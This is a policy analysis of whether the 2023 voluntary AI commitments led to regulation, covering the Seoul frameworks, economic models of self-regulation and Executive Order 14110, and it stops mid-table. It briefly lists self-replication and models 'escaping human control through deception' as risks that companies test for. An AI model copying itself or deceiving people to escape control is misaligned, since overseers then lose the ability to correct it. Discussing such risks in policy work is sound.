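# Were the 2023 voluntary AI commitments a bridge to regulation or a substitute for it?

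## What the companies promised, and how to tell a bridge from a substitute

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight promises to the White House about the safety, security and openness of their work. Eight more companies made nearly the same promises that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. No statute required these promises, which this report calls the 2023 commitments. President Joe Biden's administration presented them as a first step that would give the public some protection while the government worked on rules. Critics feared that they would take the place of rules. Enough has happened since to judge both expectations, and the question has come up again because President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed another voluntary agreement, on the most capable AI models, in September 2026.

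### Who signed, and what they promised

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet of 21 July, lists the first seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In July 2024 it announced that Apple had signed, bringing the total to sixteen.

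The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, opens with a short preamble explaining the administration's aims, then lists the companies' eight promises. Two technical terms recur in the list. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it could fail or how others might misuse it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's consent.

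| Theme | Promise | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models with their own staff and outside experts, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, control of physical systems, self-copying, and bias |
| Safety | 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for common safety standards, and work towards sharing information with governments on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
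| Security | 3. Protection of weights | Limit access to unreleased weights to staff who need it, watch for insider threats, and store the weights securely |
| Security | 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses and report them responsibly |
| Trust | 5. Marking of AI-made media | Develop watermarks or data on origin for AI-generated sound and images, and tools to check whether a company's system made a given piece |
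| Trust | 6. Public reports | Publish a report on each significant new model, with its safety tests, limits, suitable uses and effects on society |
| Trust | 7. Research on societal risks | Give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy |
| Trust | 8. Public benefit | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and the training of students and workers |

The promises vary in how definite they are. An outsider can check whether a company has a bounty programme or has published a report on a new model, but would struggle to tell whether it has broken its promise to prioritise research on societal risks. Even the more definite promises leave much open. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the companies had agreed on no common set of tests for red-teaming, no precise standard for watermarks,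 and no rule on how detailed their reports should be. It added that many AI companies already practised red-teaming.

Five of the eight promises also apply only to some models. In July the companies limited every promise that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This excluded the chatbots the public was using that summer and any later model that was no stronger. (A frontier model now usually means one at or near the most capable level of its time, and lawmakers often identify such models by the computing power used to train them.) The other three promises, on information sharing, societal research and public benefit, have no such limit because they mention no particular models.

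The September signatories' model promises, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), cover anything more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This change from the July wording makes sense for a firm such as Adobe or Salesforce, which might never have built anything stronger than GPT-4 and so might never have been covered by the July promises. The September signatories also have more leeway. They have to red-team for a given danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their information sharing has to fit privacy law and existing contracts.

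### What the parties wrote about the purpose

Three passages bear on what the promises were for, and the administration and the companies did not write them together in one voice.

In the July preamble, the White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and added that managing AI would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". This is the deal's clearest statement that binding rules were the goal, but it comes before the companies' list and is not part of it. The companies' own wording is weaker, describing the promises as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". That doesn't oblige any of them to support a law, so a company could keep all eight promises and still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

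The companies' list also has an expiry clause. The companies "intend" the promises to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause is worded identically in the July and September lists. "Intend" is weaker than "commit", the verb the companies use for most of the rest. "Substantially the same issues" refers to what a regulation covers, not how strict it is, so a mild law on red-teaming could arguably release the companies from a more demanding promise. The clause also does not specify whose regulations count. A federal statute surely would, but it is arguable whether a Californian law, a European law or a presidential order would, and nobody has the job of deciding.

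The expiry clause ends the promises if regulation comes, but that doesn't prove they were a bridge to it. If regulation never comes, the same clause leaves the promises in place permanently.

By September the administration was calling the promises "an important bridge to government action", a broader term than July's "binding obligations". The White House mentioned an executive order that it was already drafting and bipartisan legislation that it would pursue. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can withdraw it. A statute binds until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order alone could therefore satisfy the September wording, though hardly the July wording.

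The image changed again in July 2024, when the White House wrote that its executive order had "built on" the promises and called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". A cornerstone is meant to stay in place, so the word fits awkwardly with the idea of a bridge that would serve only until something firmer replaced it. But it may be no more than a press officer's choice of metaphor.

The deal's makers described it as provisional, but little in its text would hold anyone to the next step. It sets no deadline for a law, mentions no particular bill, assigns no agency or outside body to check on the companies, and includes no penalty. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster reprinted on Mondaq, described US legislators as still gathering information and not close to a national AI law. WilmerHale judged the promises "often broadly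 worded" and without any means of enforcement, but still considered the deal the administration's most serious move so far towards a regulatory structure.

Under a law that predates the commitments, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, which might include publicly promising one thing and doing another. But deception is easier to show when the promise is specific, and several of the eight commitments were not.

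### Bletchley, Seoul and the origin of safety frameworks

The July 2023 commitments do not include a promise to adopt a safety framework, which readers who know the later AI laws may expect to find. A safety framework is a published document in which a company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. Typically the company describes capabilities that would be dangerous, such as real help with building a biological weapon, and states what it will do if tests find them. The companies promised to test their models and report on them, but did not promise to decide in advance which test results would make them stop.

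That idea came from a research non-profit, METR, which was then called ARC Evals and had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy of this kind on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how much catastrophic harm they could do, with stricter precautions at each level. Anthropic noted that its precautions for the models of the day overlapped significantly with its White House promises. For the next level up, it went beyond those promises by agreeing in advance to act on test results. It undertook not to deploy a model if expert attackers could draw any meaningful catastrophic misuse out of it, and it contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

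The British government took up the idea within weeks. While preparing for the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, it asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government recommended "responsible capability scaling" to the industry. Under this approach, a company should set out in advance which risks it will watch for, whom it will notify, and at what level of danger it will slow or pause its work. The government said these practices were a point of reference, not government policy that anyone had to enact.

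The summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two documents that are easy to confuse. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was an agreement only among governments, in which twenty-eight countries and the European Union encouraged developers, in general terms, to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. Companies took part in a smaller meeting on the second day. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU met firms including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and recognised the importance of working together on tests of the next generation of models, before and after release. A statement in the UK Parliament was firmer about the companies' role, reporting that they had agreed to support independent evaluation of their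 next models.

Unlike the White House deal, Bletchley included a government body with its own testers, the UK's new AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave the reason in the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, saying that companies should not be relied on "to mark their own homework". The companies still had no legal duty to give the institute a model.

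The companies promised to publish safety frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen had already made the White House promises. The others included xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish its framework before the AI summit in France in early 2025. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

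A separate paragraph of the Seoul text lists the eight White House promises almost one by one as current best practices, so the framework was plainly an addition to them. Seoul also differed in form, because the companies agreed to deliver a specific product by a set date, which makes it possible to tell who delivered. But the text has no expiry clause and doesn't mention future legislation. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, published that day, quoted some experts who did raise regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the deal but thought that regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, expected it to help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

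To some extent the Seoul signatories promised what the leading firms among them were already doing. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Google DeepMind announced its own version four days before the summit (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025.

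The origin of safety frameworks matters because some of the later laws are about them. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. The central idea of such a law goes back to METR, Anthropic's policy and the Seoul summit. Anyone who credits that idea to the White House deal of July 2023 has to show some further link between the two.

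### Bridge, substitute or stopgap

There are three main readings of the 2023 commitments. On the bridge reading, the promises were temporary and helped bring about binding rules. On the substitute reading, they took the place of binding rules, by design or in effect, and made such rules less likely. On the stopgap reading, they filled the time before any law without making one more or less likely.

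The bridge reading needs an account of how promises become law. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) offers a good one, although it is about safety frameworks, not the White House list. Companies can write and revise voluntary policies quickly and use them as a "testbed" to learn which evaluations work and which precautions are practical. When governments write rules, they can then build on existing practice and hire people who have done the work. METR did not expect legislators to simply copy these policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than the companies had set for themselves. One might add that a company that has publicly promised a step will find it awkward to tell a legislature that the step is impossible.

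Voluntary commitments can also become a substitute for regulation through an equally ordinary process. A government that has just announced an agreement feels less pressure to legislate, and companies can tell legislators that the matter is in hand. As early as October 2023, METR rewrote a paragraph of its post because readers feared people would think it was presenting voluntary policies as a good substitute for regulation. In the revised paragraph, METR says they are not, "now or in the future".

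METR's disclaimer establishes what METR wanted, but not what effect its idea had. Similarly, the July preamble is good evidence that the White House meant the deal as a bridge, but a deal meant as a bridge can become a substitute if it makes the subject seem less urgent. Conversely, companies may sign a deal hoping to head off a law and later find their own wording in one. What people wrote and said at the time shows their intentions, but judging the effect requires looking at what legislators did afterwards, and why.

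Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. Did a binding rule on the same matter follow? A law on some other aspect of AI, such as its use in hiring, does not count for much here.
2. Does the rule take over the content of the promises? The word for this is codification: writing into binding law something that companies had promised or were already doing voluntarily.
3. Is there evidence that the promises made the rule more or less likely?
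4. Is the rule still in force?

Evidence of influence is the hardest to find, because the order of events proves little. The European Union's AI Act is binding, covers the most capable models, and became law in 2024, the year after the White House deal. But a draft was already under negotiation when the seven companies signed, as Morrison Foerster noted in July 2023, so their promises cannot have prompted the Act. They might still have influenced clauses that negotiators settled later. Evidence of that could include a drafting paper that refers to the promises, a legislator who cites them, or wording too similar to be a coincidence. Evidence that the promises were a substitute for regulation could include a minister who gives them as a reason to wait, or a company that uses them to argue against a bill.

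A rule strongly supports the bridge reading if its content follows the promises, it shows signs of their influence and it remains in force. Without signs of influence, the stopgap reading fits just as well. If the rule has lapsed, the promises may have led to binding law only for a time.

Showing that the promises were a substitute for regulation requires some evidence that lawmakers would have acted, or acted sooner, if the companies had promised nothing. The absence of a rule is not enough, because most bills fail in any legislature, even when there is no voluntary deal.

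## What officials, companies and critics said the promises were for

### The administration: promises now, a law later

In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a speech on 21 July, Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and "a promising step". He said that managing the risks of AI would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", and promised to take executive action within weeks and to work with both parties on legislation. He wanted Congress to limit the collection of personal data and ban targeted advertising to children, but did not say what an AI law should contain.

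In June 2023 Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told the podcast Pod Save America that companies would soon announce commitments. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that the voluntary approach came partly from a worry that regulation would move too slowly for the technology. On the day of the deal, Zients told Axios (2023) that one lesson from social media was that "we've got to move fast". But he said the government would also need legislation to hire experts, get the authority to hold companies accountable, and "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring".

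Speed is a reason to have something in place before a law arrives, which fits the stopgap reading. Zients's wish to hardwire the companies' actions goes further, because it means writing them into law, so he was describing a bridge. He told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but according to the report, carried by Michigan Public (2023), the White House had no exact plan for dealing with a company that broke them in the meantime.

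Ten months later the administration was still asking for a law. In the week of the Seoul summit in May 2024, NPR's Ari Shapiro asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo whether her department's AI Safety Institute had the power to stop a company from doing something harmful. "Ultimately, Congress needs to act," she answered (Tri States Public Radio, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI*). She said the department could work on the science and set standards, but fines and criminal penalties would need legislation. Earlier in the interview she had said that the government would test all the most sophisticated models before release. Without a law, it could do so only if the companies agreed.

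### The companies: two mentions of law out of seven

Of the seven July signatories, only Inflection and OpenAI mentioned new laws or regulation in their statements that day. Inflection came closest to describing the commitments as a bridge to regulation. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), Inflection AI called the deal a small first step and hoped that voluntary measures would in time lead to "comprehensive regulation". It also asked for one immediate law, a ban on using AI and chatbots in electioneering, which none of the eight promises mentions. That September its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, argued that the United States should use its control over Nvidia's chips to make others adopt AI rules, as Gordon (2023) reported in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption*.

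Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said in the company's *Moving AI governance forward* that policymakers around the world were considering new laws for highly capable systems, and that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion. On this account, companies would supply some of the content of future laws, but Makanju did not say whether OpenAI wanted those laws.

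The other five left legislation out:

- Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* that the promises created "a foundation", and looked forward to talks on an international code of conduct. Microsoft also undertook to advocate a national registry of high-risk AI systems, which is as near as it came to asking for regulation.
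- Google expected the promises to support the efforts of the G7, the OECD and national governments, according to Google's *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*.
- Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, spoke of "an important first step" towards guardrails and "a model for other governments to follow", in a statement to FedScoop for *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.
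- Amazon and Anthropic sent short statements to the technology site CNET for *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Pledge AI Safety and Security at White House*. Amazon wrote of safeguards for consumers, and Anthropic wanted all AI companies to join "a race for AI safety".

A company's silence in a press statement is weak evidence of what it wanted. The same CNET article recalled that Microsoft had published a 40-page report in May arguing that AI needed regulation. Anthropic's silence lasted four days, until its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that legislation could go further than the White House promises by requiring all models to be tested and to meet set standards before deployment. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he also proposed requiring frontier developers to follow strict cybersecurity standards for storing their systems. These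 proposals would have turned two of the eight promises, on testing and on protecting model weights, into stricter legal duties. Amodei accepted that the standards might slow AI development substantially.

Amodei's testimony shows that a signatory could sincerely want the promises to become law. But in their statements, none of the seven companies asked Congress to write the eight promises into law, and only Inflection said outright that it hoped regulation would follow.

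### A first step, a publicity exercise, or a better way to govern

Several groups that welcomed the deal also asked for a law. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Common Dreams (2023) that the promises were "only a first step" and that the country needed enforceable requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center agreed in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and urged both Congress and federal regulators to act. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, Paul Scharre called the promises "a valuable first step" that "must lead towards future binding regulations", and his colleague Michael Depp complained that the administration's many AI initiatives had mostly been non-binding. The Center for AI Safety, in *Leading AI Companies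 Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, also hoped that the promises would lead to binding measures.

Senators responded in much the same way. Ed Markey thought Congress had to legislate "before it's too late", and Richard Blumenthal called the promises a sound start but "insufficient without new laws", according to a second Axios report the following week. Mark Warner asked Biden to extend the commitments to more kinds of AI product, while accepting that making laws was Congress's responsibility. He evidently saw no conflict between asking for more promises and asking for a law.

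In Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines*, Justin Kloczko called the deal closer to a public relations move than to meaningful action, because the companies already did much of what they were promising. An executive order requiring companies to follow the government's existing AI guidelines would have answered his objection.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew for *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that the government should regulate in the public interest, not compromise with companies. Bender guessed that the White House had turned to promises because a divided Congress left it few other options, and that it wanted "to look like they're doing something". If that guess was right, the deal was poor regulation but did not displace anything better, because Congress was not about to pass anything. This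 supports the stopgap reading more than the substitute reading, even though Bender was among the deal's harshest critics.

The Axios report charged more directly that voluntary commitments had been a tactic for heading off laws that technology companies found onerous. In its account, lawmakers propose a bill, companies offer a new promise to show they can manage the problem themselves, and the bill fails. Axios listed political advertising, online privacy and content moderation as areas where this had happened. But it also gave other reasons for the failure of social media bills, including party disputes, uninterested congressional leaders and heavy lobbying. It also said AI might be different, because most companies now accepted that some regulation was inevitable and wanted to influence its contents.

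A few commentators supported using promises in place of laws. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, backed the deal. They argued that governments and companies can write and revise "soft law", meaning rules without legal force, much faster than statutes. They wanted the administration to persuade the European Union to follow the American example and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the proposed AI Act. This is the clearest argument from the time for treating the promises as a substitute for regulation.

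Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also preferred promises, but for a different reason. Nonnecke had told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write the test they would be graded on. But on 31 July, Nonnecke's *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) argued that the commitments might be the strongest steps possible in the United States, because party politics blocked legislation and courts might strike down a law that forced companies to disclose data. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court had found that a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish data on political advertisements violated their freedom of speech. A company that discloses voluntarily can't raise that objection. However, Nonnecke overstated what the companies had offered. They had promised tools for recognising their own AI-made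 media, but no tools to give auditors and researchers access to their data and models.

Some early commentators left open whether the promises would lead to regulation or take its place. Morrison Foerster thought the promises might guide future regulation "or perhaps forestall regulation". A newsletter article, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, said that keeping them in good faith could ease the pressure for top-down control.

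### How a promise could prevent a law

People have long suspected, in fields other than AI, that promises prevent laws, and economists have worked out when to expect this. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett did so for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998), a working paper that the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000. Their argument has five premises, which apply to AI as follows.

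1. A law would cost the companies more than a promise.
2. A law needs supporters who will inform themselves, organise and lobby for it, and they will do so only if they expect to gain more than they spend.
3. A promise gives those supporters part of what they want, so they have less left to gain from a law.
4. If the promise is generous enough, the remaining gain is smaller than the cost of a campaign, and the supporters give up.
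5. The companies foresee all this and promise just enough to produce it.

Maxwell and colleagues model this as a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of entering politics. If they enter, lobbying by both sides determines how much more the firms must cut. In the last stage, the firms produce and sell their goods, bearing the cost of all the cuts. Larger voluntary cuts benefit consumers whether or not they enter politics, but each further cut benefits them more if they stay out, so a large enough voluntary cut can keep them out.

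Firms can use voluntary promises to head off a consumer campaign only when organising one is neither very expensive nor very cheap. If it is very expensive, consumers will never campaign, so firms have no need to offer anything. If it is very cheap, firms would have to give up too much to prevent it. The strategy works across a wider range of costs when firms can coordinate their offer, because no firm then has to worry about paying for protection that its rivals get for free. Whatever its intention, the White House solved that problem by bringing seven competitors together to make the same promises.

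AI differs from the model in two ways that make it harder for voluntary promises to prevent a law. First, the economists assume that the voluntary cut is binding, for example because a firm has built it into its factory. An AI company could drop its promise to the White House at any time, so a well-informed supporter of regulation should have given it less weight. Second, groups such as EPIC were already lobbying, so they did not have to organise from nothing. But a promise that a company can later abandon is easy to make, and it may still weaken support for a law among people who don't follow the subject closely.

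Maxwell and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions about how lobbying works, successful self-regulation leaves both firms and consumers better off than if they had fought over a law. Both sides save the cost of lobbying. Consumers could still fight for a law, and from a stronger position than before, so if they choose not to, they must prefer self-regulation. This complicates the critics' case and gives some theoretical support to people like Castro and Omaar. But the comparison is with the law that lobbying would have produced, which in the model is already weaker than the ideal one. Self-regulation may be even further from what is best for society.

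The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered them. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found lower releases in states where that threat was greater. This supports the idea that companies act voluntarily when they fear a law, but it doesn't show that their action prevented one.

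*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to learning about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The AI commitments came close to that condition, since Tim Fist of CNAS pointed out in July 2023 that the seven signatories included most of the organisations able to build frontier models. However, responses to an experiment about environmental programmes may not predict how senators would vote on AI.

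Lyon and Maxwell also considered agreements in which the government takes part, as the White House did in 2023. Economists had previously treated such agreements as a cheap way to forestall regulation that the government was threatening. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) proposed that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out stronger ones. Bender's guess about the divided Congress is a specific case of this argument. An agreement of this kind is a stopgap, since it can't displace a law that had no chance of passing.

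### The Honest Ads Act

The nearest precedent for American critics was the Honest Ads Act, a bill on online political advertising. Amy Klobuchar, one of the senators who told Axios in July 2023 that Congress must act on AI, had fought for the bill before social media platforms introduced their own transparency measures.

Senators proposed the Honest Ads Act on 19 October 2017, after Facebook disclosed that Russia had bought political advertisements during the 2016 election, according to WordDisk's *Honest Ads Act*. The bill would have held online platforms to the same disclosure rules for political advertising as broadcasters and cable companies, according to Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law's *Honest Ads Act*.

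Mark Zuckerberg had announced voluntary changes to Facebook's handling of political advertisements the month before, which The Verge Today (2017) suggested might have been an attempt to avoid regulation. A law review note, *Regulating the Most Accessible Marketplace of Ideas in History*, also linked new advertising policies at Facebook, Google and Twitter to the threat of a law. Twitter endorsed the bill in April 2018. Google was working on a public file of political advertisements but had not backed the bill, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Self-regulation isn't enough for online political ads* (2018).

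By October 2018 the bill had stalled. The Verge Today (2018) reported that it lost momentum when Facebook put its own rules in place and agreed to abide by the bill's terms. This sequence is what one would expect from the economic argument. An op-ed from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also used a voluntary measure as a reason not to legislate, arguing that Facebook's planned archive of all advertisements would inform users better than the disclosures in the bill.

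The sequence has other explanations. The Verge Today also reported that Mitch McConnell, then Senate majority leader, had questioned the need for the bill and had not brought it to a vote. McConnell took a broad view of free speech and might have blocked it whatever Facebook did. Campaigners and congressional staff also told Quartz, for *Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's battle to kill the Honest Ads Act*, that Facebook was quietly fighting the bill while welcoming regulation in public. If so, ordinary lobbying may have stalled the bill, and the voluntary rules may have helped to hide that lobbying.

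The later history of the Honest Ads Act makes the economists' fourth premise look doubtful in this case. The bill's supporters kept pursuing it by putting it into a larger bill, the For the People Act, which passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate in two successive Congresses. If the platforms' rules did help to stop the Honest Ads Act, they probably did so by giving its opponents in the Senate a respectable argument. That would have mattered only if some of those opponents could otherwise have been persuaded to support the bill.

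### What a company could gain by signing: an invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI law would cost companies 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so their expected cost is 50 (50% of 100). They could make a promise that costs 20 to keep. That work would count towards compliance with any later law, so a law costing 100 would then cost them only 80 more. Whether the promise saves them money depends on how it changes the chance of a law passing and what that law requires.

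| What happens | Chance of a law | Expected cost to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| They make no promise | 50% | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| The promise makes a law less likely | 20% | 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 36 |
| The promise does not affect the law | 50% | 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 |
| The promise makes a law more likely | 70% | 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76 |
| The promise makes a law more likely but milder, with a total cost of 60 | 70% | 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 48 |

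With these numbers, a promise that does not change the content of the law saves money only if it lowers the chance of a law to below 37.5%, the point at which the expected cost is again 50. A promise that raises the chance to 70% saves money only if the resulting law costs less than about 63 in total.

The substitute reading fits the second row, where companies have an obvious reason to sign. But signing saves them something only if there was a real chance of a law. If the chance was 5%, the companies' expected cost without a promise would be only 5, and spending 20 to reduce it would make no sense. The reading therefore holds only if Congress might well have acted in 2023 or 2024 and the promises satisfied someone whose support a law needed. The senators and campaigners who spoke in public that July were clearly not satisfied, so any effect must have been on less committed legislators or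 on the leaders who decide which bills get a vote.

If the promises were a bridge to regulation, companies signed a deal that made regulation more likely, which in the fourth row leaves them 26 worse off than doing nothing. They may have signed because they expected to shape the law, as in the last row. Axios reported roughly this, saying that AI companies were going to lawmakers early to have their ideas taken into account. In that case the promises would have led to a binding rule but also weakened it, so evidence that they were a bridge would not show whether the public got a better law than it would have had otherwise.

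Another explanation is that some careful companies wanted a law because they would gain if it bound their careless rivals, a benefit the table leaves out. Amodei told the Senate that even if Anthropic and other responsible developers reduced the risks, "not every actor will behave responsibly".

The stopgap reading corresponds to the third row, where the promise costs the companies 10 more than making none. They would then need some other reason to sign, such as goodwill in Washington or a better reputation with customers. Or the promise may have cost them very little, since WilmerHale and Consumer Watchdog both noted that companies were already doing much of what they promised. A company that already spends the 20 has an expected cost of 60 whether it signs or not, so even a small chance of preventing a law or gaining some influence over it makes signing worthwhile. That companies signed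 is therefore weak evidence of what they expected to follow.

### Promises as proof that a rule is practical

The economists' argument doesn't account for the possibility that a promise could make a law easier to pass. In their model, everybody already knows what compliance would cost, so a company's voluntary action teaches legislators nothing about whether a rule is practical. But legislators had a lot to learn about AI in 2023. Hardly anyone outside the companies knew how much testing a frontier model would cost or how long it would delay a release, and a company opposed to a bill could say that its requirements were unworkable.

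Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought that promises could weaken the objection that regulation would stifle innovation. In comments that Common Dreams reported on the day of the deal, he wrote that voluntary efforts help to show that guardrails are not "the end of the world or even the end of innovation". Once a company has tested its models with outside experts and still released them on time, legislators can cite that record if the company claims that a testing law would ruin it.

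For this to happen, companies have to keep their promises well and openly enough for outsiders to see that the measures work. Fist wanted the commitments to include ways for companies to prove they had met them, particularly on security, where compliance on paper can fall well short of proper security.

The feasibility argument also came up over the Honest Ads Act. In October 2017, after a platform announced plans to disclose political ads, Meredith McGehee of the campaign-reform group Issue One called the plans "an important admission" that platforms could already track such ads. McGehee added that company guidelines were no replacement for action by Congress, and that industry trade groups were lobbying for self-regulation instead. The platforms' plans removed the objection that compliance with the bill was impossible, but they also made it possible to argue that the bill was unnecessary.

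## Executive Order 14110: promises partly made binding, then revoked

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first seven companies signed, Biden issued Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed federal agencies on matters ranging from civil rights to recruiting AI specialists from abroad. But section 4.2(a) put legal duties on AI companies, and these overlapped with several of the 2023 commitments. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so it was in force for less than fifteen months.

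### What section 4.2(a) required

The White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first group was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its maker had added safeguards against such uses.

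Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the order used computing power as an interim test. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

The second group was anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, who had to report its location and computing power. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model to the 10^26-operation threshold. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster runs at its maximum throughout.

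Developers in the first group had to keep the government informed about three things:

- **Training:** what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and digital measures that protected them.
- **Red-team results:** how the model performed in tests based on government guidelines, and what the company had done to improve the results or strengthen security.

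The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days to write those guidelines. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These closely follow the subjects in the July promise on red-teaming, in the same order, and omit only the last one, bias. The overlap is good evidence that the order's drafters worked from the promises, or at least from the same notes.

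Companies had to report their test results but did not have to pass the tests. A company that found its new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would have complied with section 4.2(a) by sending the Commerce Department that result and a description of whatever it had done about it, even if that was very little. Nothing in the section would have stopped the company from releasing the model the next day. Before NIST issued its guidelines, the order did not clearly require companies to test at all, since it covered only the results of testing "that the company has conducted".

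Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* reports that a White House spokesperson told MIT Technology Review the mandate would be enforceable and apply to all future commercial AI models in the United States. That overstated the mandate's reach, because models below the threshold would have been exempt.

### The eight promises and the order compared

| Promise | Result | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
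| 1. Red-teaming | Reporting made mandatory; methods turned into guidance | Companies above the threshold had to report results, and NIST had to write guidelines for testing |
| 2. Information sharing | Partly made mandatory | Companies had to inform the government, but not one another |
| 3. Protection of weights | Reporting made mandatory | Companies had to describe their protections, but the order set no minimum standard |
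| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Left out | Companies had no duty to offer bounties or prizes |
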